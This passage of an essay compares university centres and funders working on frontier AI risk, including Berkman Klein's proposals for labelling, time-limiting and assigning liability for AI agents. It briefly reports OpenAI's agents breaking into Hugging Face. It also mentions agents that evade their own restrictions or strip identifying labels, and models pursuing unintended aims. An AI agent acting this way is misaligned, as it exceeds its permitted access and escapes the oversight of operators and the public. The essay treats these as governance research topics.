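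Setting limits on unacceptable risk is the hardest part. Under NIST's framework, an organisation should already stop development and deployment safely when catastrophic risks are present, until it can manage them. But each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to set the limits in advance, which makes it harder to change them once a valuable model is ready.

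A Berkeley team led by Deepika Raman, one of the profile's co-authors, went further in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The team proposed thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. It advised aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because waiting for precise data would leave a company with none. I think that is right, although a company can also more easily decide that it has not crossed an imprecise threshold. Neither Stanford's Index nor Oxford's paper on open problems in risk management proposes such thresholds.

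Version 1.1 of the profile, from January 2025, was its first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. It comes with an introductory quick guide and a retrospective test of the profile. Such tests can show whether a developer could follow the guidance, but not whether doing so would have prevented harm.

### Reports, standards and their use by officials

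*When AI Builds AI* came out about six months after the workshop, soon enough to inform a bill or a hearing, but reports of this kind also go out of date quickly. A standard takes longer to have an effect, but people build procedures around it, and those procedures can stay in use after a change of government. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, while NIST's framework stayed in place. Even so, in its AI plan of July 2025, his administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Berkeley can update its own profile but does not control the NIST framework it is based on.

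CSET says that it does not advocate policies, whereas members of the Berkeley team, writing in Tech Policy Press, called for compulsory standards with criteria for unacceptable risk and for regulators with enough authority and money to enforce them.

CSET and Berkeley both miss some external review by working largely outside journals. At CSET, referees would mostly check methods, such as who attended a workshop and how far their views can represent a field. Berkeley would benefit more from an outside comparison of companies that used the profile with companies that did not. Few journals would ask for that comparison before publishing guidelines, so peer review might not have supplied it.

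Officials use some of CSET's work, though most of the evidence for this comes from the centre itself. CSET lists citations by the White House, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a Senate hearing at which CSET's study of American technology companies' ties to China was featured and quoted at length. In 2025 its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defence contract awards, and CSET says the results informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Nearly all these examples concern competition with China. The record on frontier risk is shorter, although Toner testified to a Senate committee on AI governance in September 2024.

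There is less public evidence that officials have used Berkeley's profile. It is easy to adopt because it closely fits NIST's framework, but companies can also follow the framework without it or use the generative AI profile that NIST itself published in July 2024. The influence of Berkeley's profile would be hard to see anyway, because companies can adopt its steps without citing it.

Among the eight questions used to compare the centres, Berkeley has done the most work on risk thresholds, model evaluations and company safety practices. CSET is strongest on compute governance and, more recently, on loss of control through automated research. It has also published on open-weight models, and *Decoding Intentions* treats verification as one way for a state to make its promises believable. CSET's last two annual reports list no projects on liability, which is less surprising for a centre in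 a school of foreign service than it would be for one in a law school.

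## Harvard: how far established centres took up frontier risk

Harvard has an AI centre in its law school, the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, whose work on liability is the closest it has come to frontier risk. The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs is part of the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. Both centres had their own staff, donors and subjects long before 2023. Neither seems to have built a programme on catastrophic risk from AI, though both have studied the same AI systems under other headings.

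The counts below exclude two other Harvard centres, the Safra Center for Ethics and the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, so they do not cover the whole university.

### One talk in 91 entries

The Berkman Klein Center started in 1996 to study the effects of the internet, according to its faculty director, Jonathan Zittrain (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Its *Ethics and Governance of AI* page lists a selection of its events, news and publications on AI. Only one of the 91 entries from January 2023 to 20 November 2026 mentions catastrophic risk in its title. That entry is a February 2026 talk by the law professor Gabriel Weil on using tort law (the law of compensation for harm) to reduce that risk.

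By a rough count from titles and summaries, about two dozen more entries cover related subjects: AI agents, national security, the race with China, superintelligence, or the concentration of power. In May 2025, for example, the Berkman Klein Center hosted Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND for a discussion of artificial general intelligence and national security. Nearly all of these entries date from 2025 or 2026, so the centre turned to these subjects well after the Bletchley summit. The remaining entries, at least two-thirds of the total, announce new fellows or cover privacy, copyright, working conditions, chatbots as companions and similar subjects.

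Most of the frontier material consists of talks, often by visitors. Only four of the 91 entries are labelled "publication": a collection of very short stories, a tool that shows users what a chatbot infers about them, a comparison of American and European bills, and an article on quantum technology. As at Stanford, though, professors publish a lot of work that their centre does not list.

The Belfer Center's record is harder to count. According to its annual report, it published over 200 pieces of research and analysis in 2025 and held more than 60 events on nuclear security and strategic stability alone. None of the works featured in the report has catastrophic AI risk in its title.

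Much of the Belfer Center's AI work comes from a programme on emerging technology that began in September 2024. *Highlights of the 2024-2025 Achievements of the ETSAGP Program* describes six fellows, three faculty projects and an effort to build AI tools for diplomacy. In 2025 the programme added an initiative on biosecurity and AI-enabled biotechnology, which holds closed meetings. The centre calls the subject biosecurity, but it would also be catastrophic risk by any definition if the meetings cover engineered pandemics.

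| Treatment of severe risk from AI | Berkman Klein | Belfer |
|---|---|---|
| Names catastrophic risk | Weil's talk on tort law | No title featured for 2025 |
| Studies the same systems under another name | AI agents, national security, concentration of power | Autonomous weapons, AI-enabled biotechnology, technological surprise from China |
| Does neither | Privacy, copyright, relationships with chatbots, young people's safety | AI tools for negotiation, AI in democracy movements, data centres and the electricity grid |

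Belfer studies war between great powers, one of the four catastrophes in Dafoe's 2018 agenda. It also employs people who know how to check whether a state is hiding nuclear weapons work, expertise close to what Oxford's researchers need to verify AI agreements. Belfer's account of 2025 describes no project that applies this expertise to AI. Belfer had the necessary contacts, since its director, Meghan O'Sullivan, co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report on frontier AI.

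### Who answers for an AI agent?

Berkman Klein's most substantial work on advanced systems concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, describing agents as "dials", meaning that a system can be more or less of an agent. In *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* (The Atlantic, July 2024), he singled out three features: the ability to act on a vague goal, to affect the outside world, and to run indefinitely.

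Zittrain suggested that internet standards could label agents' traffic. Agents could also stop by default after a set time or number of actions, and those built to run indefinitely might need something like a licence plate. Zittrain, Frazier and Patja (2024) discuss how to achieve such control in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, where Zittrain refers listeners to a report on agents by Georgetown's CSET.

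The time limit is the best of these ideas. An owner may lose interest in an agent, go bankrupt or die while the agent carries on trading shares or sending emails. An expiry date deals with this case without anyone having to prove in advance that the agent is dangerous, so it requires much less evidence than a ban would. It will not stop a malicious operator, who can easily remove the limit, and it is not much use against an agent that can get round its own restrictions.

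Berkman Klein returned to these questions in March 2026 at a two-day workshop organised by Zittrain, the executive director Alex Pascal and the chief AI scientist Josh Joseph. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* says they were responding to the attention that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had received. The workshop's questions covered licence plates for agents and large, coordinated teams of agents (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Four months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which could not tell whose they were. A reliable label would have shown this at once, unless the agents had found a way to remove it.

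Labels are useful mainly if somebody is legally responsible for the agent. In the Harvard Gazette (2026), a colleague who teaches a course on agents with Zittrain and Joseph explained their approach by comparing agents to canines. If a Pomeranian bites you, you can sue its owner, but if a wolf bites you, there is nobody to sue. The three have since developed the comparison along two dimensions, domesticity and dangerousness.

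Separating the two is useful because they raise different legal problems. A company's customer-service agent is domestic because the company that runs it is easy to find, and the remaining question is how careful the company should have been. Common law has traditionally been stricter with people who keep wild animals than with dog owners, and a court could likewise hold the operator of a very capable agent liable without proof of carelessness. An agent running on stolen or freely downloaded weights, with no known operator, is more like a wolf that nobody keeps. Stricter liability would not help there, because the victim has no one to sue. Dealing with such agents requires identification, expiry dates or some way of shutting them down.

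Even an identifiable owner may be unable to pay. A company facing claims for a million deaths would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims' families, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid the largest disasters. In his published work, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become much worse. The company would pay while it still exists, and the amount would reflect the disaster it risked as well as the harm it did. This works only if smaller cases come first and courts can estimate how bad things might have been. Still, it extends an ordinary legal tool to catastrophic risk without requiring a new regulator.

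Joseph's technical projects are also relevant to loss of control. In a review of the centre's AI work, Joseph (2026) describes one project to measure and finely control how much agency an AI agent has. Another tries to detect changes in a model's loyalty, such as whether it is following its user's instructions or those its provider trained into it. A method that detects conflicts between user and provider might also help detect a model pursuing aims that neither intended, though this is harder because researchers would not know in advance which aims to look for.

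Harvard Magazine's *Proactive AI Policy* (2024) reports that Zittrain also suggested policies to encourage data collection and disclosure, which would produce evidence about risk. Both the Stanford academics and their critics at MIT later made similar recommendations.

### A democratic alternative

The main Harvard challenge to risk as the organising idea for AI governance comes from outside both centres, from the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at the Kennedy School's Ash Center. Danielle Allen, who runs the lab, is a political theorist and former director of the Safra Center. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes kinds of technological harm and risk, reviews the frameworks that governments already use, proposes an alternative, and sets out the tasks that any policy based on it would have to accomplish. The paper first appeared in January 2024,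 and *AI and Ethics* later published the journal version (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025).

They criticise existing approaches as "reactive, punitive" and protective of the status quo. They argue that governance should advance human flourishing, which requires political stability and economic empowerment. Their philosophy, which they call power-sharing liberalism, gives weight to both protection from interference and positive liberties, such as the freedom to take part in governing. They therefore see managing "narrow risk" as only part of the job and think governments should also make large investments.

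Allen and colleagues would want to know who controls a model, who gains from it and whether citizens have any say. A regulator concerned only with catastrophe might approve the model without asking these questions, after finding that it could not help anyone build a weapon. Dafoe's agenda had raised similar questions, which *Frontier AI Regulation* mostly left out. The roadmap returns to some of them, drawing on democratic theory rather than work on existential risk.

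Its difficulty is that sharing power and preventing catastrophe can require opposite policies. Publishing a model's weights lets universities, small firms and poorer countries use it without a large company's permission, but it also lets a terrorist use it. Keeping the weights secret reduces that danger but leaves a few companies in control. A commitment to flourishing does not determine how much extra pandemic risk is worth accepting to distribute power more widely. I doubt anyone can answer that without the estimates of likelihood and severity that frontier-risk researchers are trying to produce, but those estimates cannot determine how much concentrated power a democracy should tolerate.

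### Student groups and individual researchers

Some of Harvard's most direct work on catastrophic risk has happened outside its policy centres. The AI Safety Student Team runs introductory reading groups on AI safety and policy and supports students who want to research the dangers of advanced systems. Berkman Klein's nearest equivalent is the AI Triad course, which Joseph says is meant to help AI's rival communities understand each other, including the one the student group trains people for.

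The Berkman Klein Center and the student team have had some contact. In December 2025 the centre's *Ethics and Governance of AI* page listed the team as a co-host of a postponed event on whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. When the event was rescheduled for February 2026, the page listed only a law students' association alongside the centre.

Individual researchers do frontier work too. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the MIT critique of evidence-based policy, is now listed under Harvard. He and Sören Mindermann were the lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed an international meeting of scientists on AI safety. Casper and Mindermann (2026) list only the university, not a centre. The second International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists Conor McGlynn of Harvard as a core writer. Neither case is evidence that a Harvard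 centre has taken up frontier risk.

### The funding freeze of 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration froze about $2.2bn in federal grants to Harvard, after the university rejected demands about its governance, hiring and admissions. Harvard sued. In September Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the freeze was unlawful and had violated the university's right to free speech. The government later appealed. According to a summary of university news on Harvard Magazine's *AI* page, Harvard was still fighting the effects of the administration's actions "legally and financially" at the start of an autumn term.

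The freeze mostly threatened laboratory and medical research, and there is little sign that it damaged the two centres' AI work. Belfer reported new programmes, senior appointments and doubled financial support for its student fellows in 2025, and credited much of this to gifts from the Belfer family. Berkman Klein hired Joseph as chief AI scientist in July 2025, three months after the freeze began, and announced a research initiative on AI and young people a year later. If anything, its interest in advanced systems grew after the freeze began. Both centres may have suffered less visible losses, such as help from a university under financial pressure. But the freeze cannot explain why they had done so little on catastrophic risk, because that was already true in 2023 and 2024.

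### Why catastrophic risk stayed marginal

The centres' existing missions explain much of how far they took up frontier risk. Berkman Klein has studied the internet for three decades, so its researchers treat AI agents as a new kind of internet user that needs identification, standards and a party that can be held legally liable. At Belfer, the emerging technology programme's director, Michael McQuade, says in an interview published by the Belfer Center that linking technology to policy has been in its "DNA from the beginning". In The Harvard Crimson, Mao and Patel describe the programme's launch as the first major step on technology by a new dean who wanted to close the gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. A programme with that purpose can work on AI without holding any particular view of its dangers.

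Mission explains Belfer's limited work on frontier risk less well than it explains Berkman Klein's, because Belfer already works on catastrophic risk and holds more than one event a week on nuclear issues. Its staff may simply have been busy in 2025 with the war in Ukraine and the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme.

Faculty control had different effects at the two centres. According to the Belfer Center's *Announcing Faculty Award Winners* (2025), a committee from several disciplines chose the first three projects in a fund shared with Harvard's engineering school. The winners study AI in democracy movements, trade in foundation models, and the effect of large data centres on the electricity grid. As with Stanford's similar grants, the selection probably favoured topics that appeal to several disciplines. But faculty control does not always favour old subjects. At Berkman Klein, Professor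 Zittrain helped to introduce frontier systems as a subject, and was writing about agents a year before the centre hired a chief AI scientist.

There is little evidence about how donors influenced Harvard's agenda. The Harvard Crimson reported that Bank of America would pay for the first three years of an earlier Belfer council on responsible AI. The council's themes were privacy, rights and equality, transparency, and the workforce, all of which matter to a bank. The Belfer family's gifts seem more flexible, since the centre uses them to start new research and respond to events. Judging by CSET's early years, even a donor worried about catastrophe might not have changed Harvard's agenda much.

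There is also some disagreement with the frontier agenda within the centre. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, Pascal, the executive director, argues that policymakers should resist treating AI as needing an entirely new policy vocabulary. This resembles the "normal technology" view from Princeton, whose co-author Arvind Narayanan spoke at the centre in April 2025. Yet the same magazine summarises the position of Joseph, the chief AI scientist, as treating AI like a new species. The two organised a workshop together despite that difference, and Joseph praises the centre as a "big tent". Disagreement may explain why Berkman Klein has no common position on catastrophic risk, but people who disagree could still have studied it.

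## Philanthropic and company grants and the questions they select

Harvard's donors left little evidence of what they wanted the university to study. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, published a funding call on AI governance that listed in detail the questions it would pay for. Universities, non-profits, companies and individuals could all apply.

### What Coefficient Giving offered to pay for

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* is based on the view that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm soon, perhaps within 15 years, through deliberate misuse or loss of control. The funder sought work in six areas, which the table lists alongside the eight questions used to compare the centres.

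| Area | Examples | Closest of the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Compute governance, model evaluations, security of model weights | Model evaluations; compute governance |
| Policy development | Government proposals detailed enough to debate and carry out | None in particular |
| Frontier company policy | "Red lines" for scaling up models, incident reporting, outside audits | Company safety practices; risk thresholds |
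| International AI governance | Multilateral agreements, cooperation between major states | Verification |
| Law | Liability, antitrust, legal drafting | Liability |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | How AI might cause harm, and how fast it might improve | Loss of control |

Open model weights are the only topic without an obvious category, though a study of them could fit under policy development. Liability is listed by name, but most of the centres in this comparison have done little work on it. An offer of funding is evidently not enough to make a centre take up a question, at least when the centre has no lawyers and can pay its staff from other sources.

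Coefficient Giving excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". This would have ruled out a legal study of biased hiring software, however good. The funder was willing to support research arguing that a policy was unfeasible or unwise, so a lawyer who thought licences for AI developers unworkable could have applied. It was also willing to pay for checks on the evidence behind important claims about risk. It therefore restricted the questions applicants could study more than the conclusions they could reach. Still, it said that familiarity with its general perspective on AI would probably improve an applicant's chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

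Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which the funder suggested should take no more than an hour to write. At that stage, staff looked mainly at the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and theory of change (a plausible account of how the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe). Later, they gave more weight to the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale.

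An academic referee would usually first ask whether the work was original and the method sound. A historian proposing to study why governments failed to control an earlier technology might satisfy the referee, and Coefficient Giving listed such case studies among its examples. But to get a grant, she would also have had to explain, before doing the research, how it might change AI policy. This requirement favours people who can foresee how others will use their results, which many good scholars can't do.

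The funder would consider independent researchers but generally preferred projects based at, or working closely with, an established institution such as a think tank or academic lab. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. It also set a higher bar for unrestricted support, and expected organisations seeking such support to continue work they had already done well. These rules suited university centres, especially those with a record on catastrophic risk.

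### Grants shorter than a doctorate

Coefficient Giving usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2m a year for one or two years, and to consider renewal once it had evidence of success. A two-year grant covers half of the four-year Oxford studentship described earlier, and a third of the six-year doctorates that Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* mentions in sciences such as biology. A professor who used one to take on a new student would need a renewal at about the time the student was settling on a thesis. Such a grant is better suited to a postdoctoral researcher or a student already halfway through a doctorate.

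Coefficient Giving awarded Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi of the University of Waterloo $412,500 over two years for technical work on AI agents with their doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). But the same funder has sometimes paid for longer. It gave UCLA's law school about $1.5m to hire two fellows for three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, and its 2025 grant to Oxford runs for four. A new grantee under the governance call had no assurance of funding for that long, and so had good reason to choose a question that would yield results within about 18 months.

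Some of the money went to universities. Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* reports a $2,725,000 grant, made under the call, for a laboratory led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt. Longterm Wiki's entry of the same title (2026) dates the grant to June 2025. It supports research on AI governance and "legal alignment", roughly how to make AI systems act within the law. Kolt's other interests include AI agents and AI's effect on the rule of law, according to LawAI's *Noam Kolt*.

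A second grant, of $615,000 over two years, went to Daniel Kang at Illinois (Longterm Wiki, *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*). A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Kang is studying how a developer and an outside evaluator could use such proofs to verify facts about a model while the developer keeps the weights secret. A bounded technical problem like this suits a two-year grant.

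### Why the call closed

By October 2024 the call had attracted more strong applications than staff could handle. Coefficient Giving kept it open but raised its standards, warning that it would reject some proposals it would previously have taken forward. It closed the call on 25 January 2026. The funder expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing, but wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps that they themselves considered critical.

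In an open call, a stranger can propose a question the funder has not thought of. When the funder's staff look for gaps themselves, the choice of questions depends more on what they think is missing and on the range of people they know.

The funder's wider AI portfolio has moved the same way. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects to exceed $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone. The recipients it names are a new alignment research organisation called Resolution ($160m), the non-profits Redwood Research (over $70m) and Epoch AI ($68m), and a planned institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety ($10m). None is a university centre. Staff approved the grant for the institute 12 days after the first conversation, which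 is faster than most universities could act.

Coefficient Giving now also looks for people to found new organisations, particularly among staff at AI companies, though it had been cautious about most such proposals in its governance call. In July 2026 it hired Caleb Watney, who had co-founded a Washington think tank, to run its work on American AI policy. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he says the moment requires capable institutions, "many of which don't exist yet". This may discourage existing university centres.

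A funder can also withdraw from a subject. On 7 February 2026 Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for a call on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, and 18 days later it announced that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund (Coefficient Giving, *Request for Proposals*). It promised to evaluate the proposals it already had, but expected to support fewer than planned. Coefficient Giving also funds some AI research that is not about catastrophic risk. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes one such call, worth $10m to $30m, on AI and global health and wellbeing, with particular attention to poorer countries.

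### Other philanthropic and company money

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is even more specific about the questions it funds. Its 2026 call on trustworthy AI offered grants of up to $1m, and larger ones of $1m to $5m or more, for one to three years. The first criterion was "research agenda fit". The agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), has three aims: to explain and forecast AI systems' pursuit of unintended goals, to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions, and to oversee systems that outperform their human supervisors or interact with one another.

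Proposals did not have to match a listed question exactly, but the agenda has nothing on who should pay for damage or how states could check one another's promises. A governance centre without machine-learning researchers would therefore struggle to apply. Schmidt Sciences also warned in the call that it tends to reject proposals for new tests of AI models without a credible argument that the tests measure what they are meant to measure.

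Universities pass these preferences on to their staff. Ohio State's foundation-relations office held a seminar in March 2026 where it briefed faculty on current calls from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving and demonstrated a database of more than 800 private funding opportunities. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026) also reports that faculty there had already received over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving.

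The Cooperative AI Foundation, whose grants are much smaller, supports research on how AI agents can cooperate with one another and with people. Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists $150,974 for New York University, $213,707 over several years for a Harvard project on AI tools for humanitarian negotiators, and 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) for Sophia Hatz at Uppsala. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher, will measure the abilities that could let AI systems coerce people. Coercion is a standard subject in her field, so she can do this work without leaving her discipline.

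Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn supported the AI Safety Fund, which was set up in October 2023 with over $10m. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5m in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Four went to universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

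These subjects are useful, and companies need better tests for their own purposes, although an outside test may well embarrass a company whose model fails it. A persuasive study of strict liability, however, could cost companies a lot of money, and none of the 11 project titles mentions liability or licensing. The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, used to run it, but the companies' own Frontier Model Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*).

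Companies also fund researchers through governments. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a scheme with £27m available for alignment research. OpenAI contributed £5.6m of this, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the scheme. Coefficient Giving has co-funded a programme with the US National Science Foundation.

Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition with quite different priorities, in October 2025, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). It plans to spend the $500m over five years on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* uses "security" to mean such things as the safety of driverless cars and the fairness of automated lending. Coefficient Giving's governance call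 used the word mainly for protecting models from theft. A scholar of credit algorithms could therefore apply for "security" money from Humanity AI but not from Coefficient Giving.

Humanity AI's $100m a year is less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to its main AI portfolio in 2025. Humanity AI's first pooled grants went to bodies such as the AI Now Institute and the Partnership on AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists no university among the recipients, although the member foundations also make their own grants. The two camps overlap through the Packard Foundation, which supports both Humanity AI and the AI companies' fund.

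### Influence or selection

A centre that receives a grant for catastrophic-risk research usually does that research. The grant may have led its scholars to take up these questions, or the funder may have found scholars who were already studying them.

Kolt looks like a case of selection. During his doctorate he advised Google DeepMind and was on the red team for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Noam Kolt*. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than two years before his grant. Coefficient Giving made such cases likely by asking for a track record.

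Other grants openly aim to change what people work on. In 2023 the same funder gave Princeton $500,000 over four years, partly to help two doctoral students explore a move from optimisation algorithms to AI alignment (Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Graduate Student Support*). It also paid the University of Pavia €22,000 to develop a law course on alignment, after inviting applications for courses on topics relevant to its grantmaking (Longterm Wiki's *University of Pavia — Law, Ethics, and AI Course Development*). A more recent call, which UC Santa Cruz forwarded to science faculty, seeks to bring new people into the field (UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, 2026). These descriptions show what the funder intended, but the Princeton students may have wanted to move anyway.

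Some grants change the questions scholars ask without requiring them to leave their field. Longterm Wiki's *University of Pennsylvania — AI Governance Roundtables* records $110,000 for meetings where experts would discuss how lessons from financial regulation could apply to AI governance.

Funders can change what a field studies just by selecting whom to support, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose two of ten AI policy scholars work on catastrophic risk, and a funder pays each of them to hire four like-minded researchers. Ten people now work on catastrophic risk and eight on everything else.

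The best-known academic study of the wider network is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024). They argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give priority to the distant future) and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and note that academic research groups have begun to attract sizeable donations.

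The account by Ahmed and colleagues makes selection harder to identify. A student may join a reading group, take career advice and attend a training programme years before applying for a grant, and the same circle of donors may have paid for much of it. By then she wants to study the questions the funder favours, so the grant looks like selection even though earlier funding influenced her interests. It is unclear how often this happens. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so they have little to compare the AI safety community with. That community may also be less uniform than they suggest. In 17 interviews reported in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), AI safety experts opposed the standard views more than the interviewers had expected.

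Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, by the editors of the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study, claims more broadly that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Law reviews and policy schools may face different pressures.

Transformer gives a more specific example, the popularity of research on the internal workings of AI models, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributes to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 about why colleagues who studied language processing had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." The joke suggests that students as well as funders influenced the choice. The article also describes close social ties between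 funders and researchers in Berkeley and San Francisco, which may let a few ideas dominate. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so this funding evidently doesn't prevent all criticism.

In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger defends funding unusual causes. He says that seeming weird is a drawback, but that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument and no majority or market behind them. He adds that many of his staff come from outside effective altruism, and that AI safety organisations such as Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropic support. His defence is reasonable, but the remark about Redwood implies that the money has changed what gets studied, at least outside universities.

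Grantees' replies are less informative, because few researchers who hope for a grant renewal would say in public that a donor had chosen their topic. The Waterloo announcement quotes Poupart thanking the funder for its "visionary support".

### Data that would separate the two

Coefficient Giving holds the most useful evidence in its records of applications that it nearly accepted. An analyst could compare the share of publications on catastrophic risk among winners and narrowly rejected applicants, for the three years before and after the decision. Suppose the share rose from 20 to 50 per cent among the winners and from 20 to 40 per cent among the rejected applicants. The grants would then account for roughly ten points of the winners' rise, whereas a study of the winners alone might credit the grants with all 30.

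When the bar for proposals rose in October 2024, staff began to reject some only for lack of time. Applicants from just before and just after the change should otherwise have been similar, so comparing them would help.

The comparison would still not detect scholars who changed subject in order to apply, because applicants who narrowly missed out would have done so too. To detect them, the analyst would need drafts from before the call, or a group of similar scholars who never applied. Some unsuccessful applicants will also have found money elsewhere, because Coefficient Giving could share applications with more than 20 other philanthropists. The analyst would also have to decide which papers count. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that researchers disagree on which topics belong to AI safety, although grantmakers increasingly fund it.

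There will be a further test when the call closes and the last grants run out. Scholars who were already interested in catastrophic risk should mostly keep working on it if they can find other funding. Tenured professors would be the best people to watch, because a postdoctoral researcher who changes subject may be doing so only for a salary.

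## Government grants for AI safety research at universities

Britain, the United States and Canada have all paid universities to study AI safety since 2023. The known budgets are far smaller than Coefficient Giving's current annual commitments, and philanthropists or AI companies contributed to two of the largest. Britain's first scheme mostly funded research on AI in workplaces, public services and particular industries, but its third, nine months later, funded only research on keeping AI systems under human control.

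### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced £8.5m of grants for AI safety research at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the Labour government elected that July kept the scheme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Applications for the first phase opened on 15 October 2024 and closed six weeks later. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gives the phase's budget as £4m, for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. The UK AI Safety Institute ran the phase with two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Applicants had to be based in Britain but could have foreign partners, and their host could be a university, a business, a civil society organisation or part of government, according to the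 institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (May 2024).

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI)'s grant call, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, defined its subject as the broader risks to society from using AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". AISI was already testing models for dangerous capabilities and wanted the grants to complement those tests. For example, its staff could measure how well a model supports a cyberattack, while a grantee studied how easily such an attack would damage a power grid. The suggested topics included misinformation, critical infrastructure, changes in the labour market, and the infrastructure that AI agents will need.

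According to *Strengthening AI resilience* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), over 150 outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. Academic peers therefore had much more say than they do at Coefficient Giving, where staff judge the initial submissions. The table groups the 20 winning projects by topic, based mainly on their titles.

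| Topic | Awards | Lead hosts |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and how AI systems make choices | 5 | Oxford (2), Edinburgh, King's College London, Leeds |
| Particular sectors: investment, clinical care, courts, driverless vehicles, hazardous industry | 5 | Edinburgh, Newtons Tree, Ulster, Coventry, Health and Safety Executive |
| Privacy and secure computing | 3 | Imperial, Glasgow, Southampton |
| Workers and the public sector | 3 | Cambridge, King's College London, Queen Mary |
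| Misinformation | 2 | Alan Turing Institute, Oxford |
| Learning from incidents, and accountability | 2 | Nottingham, East Anglia |

Universities lead 17 of the 20 funded projects. Several, such as Coventry and Ulster, have no well-known AI governance centre, so the scheme reached people whom the philanthropic network around Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley would probably have missed.

None of the 20 titles refers to catastrophic risk. A generous count of projects on the subject would include the five in the first row, because agents competing or colluding in ways nobody designed is a small-scale loss of control. But one of those five is about telecom networks, and another is about how a machine should choose between options when neither is better. The Health and Safety Executive's project deals with industries where accidents can kill many people, though not on a catastrophic scale.

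The absence is weak evidence of what British academics wanted to study, because the call was for research on deployment. A researcher who hoped to work on deceptive models could have applied only by presenting the work as deployment research.

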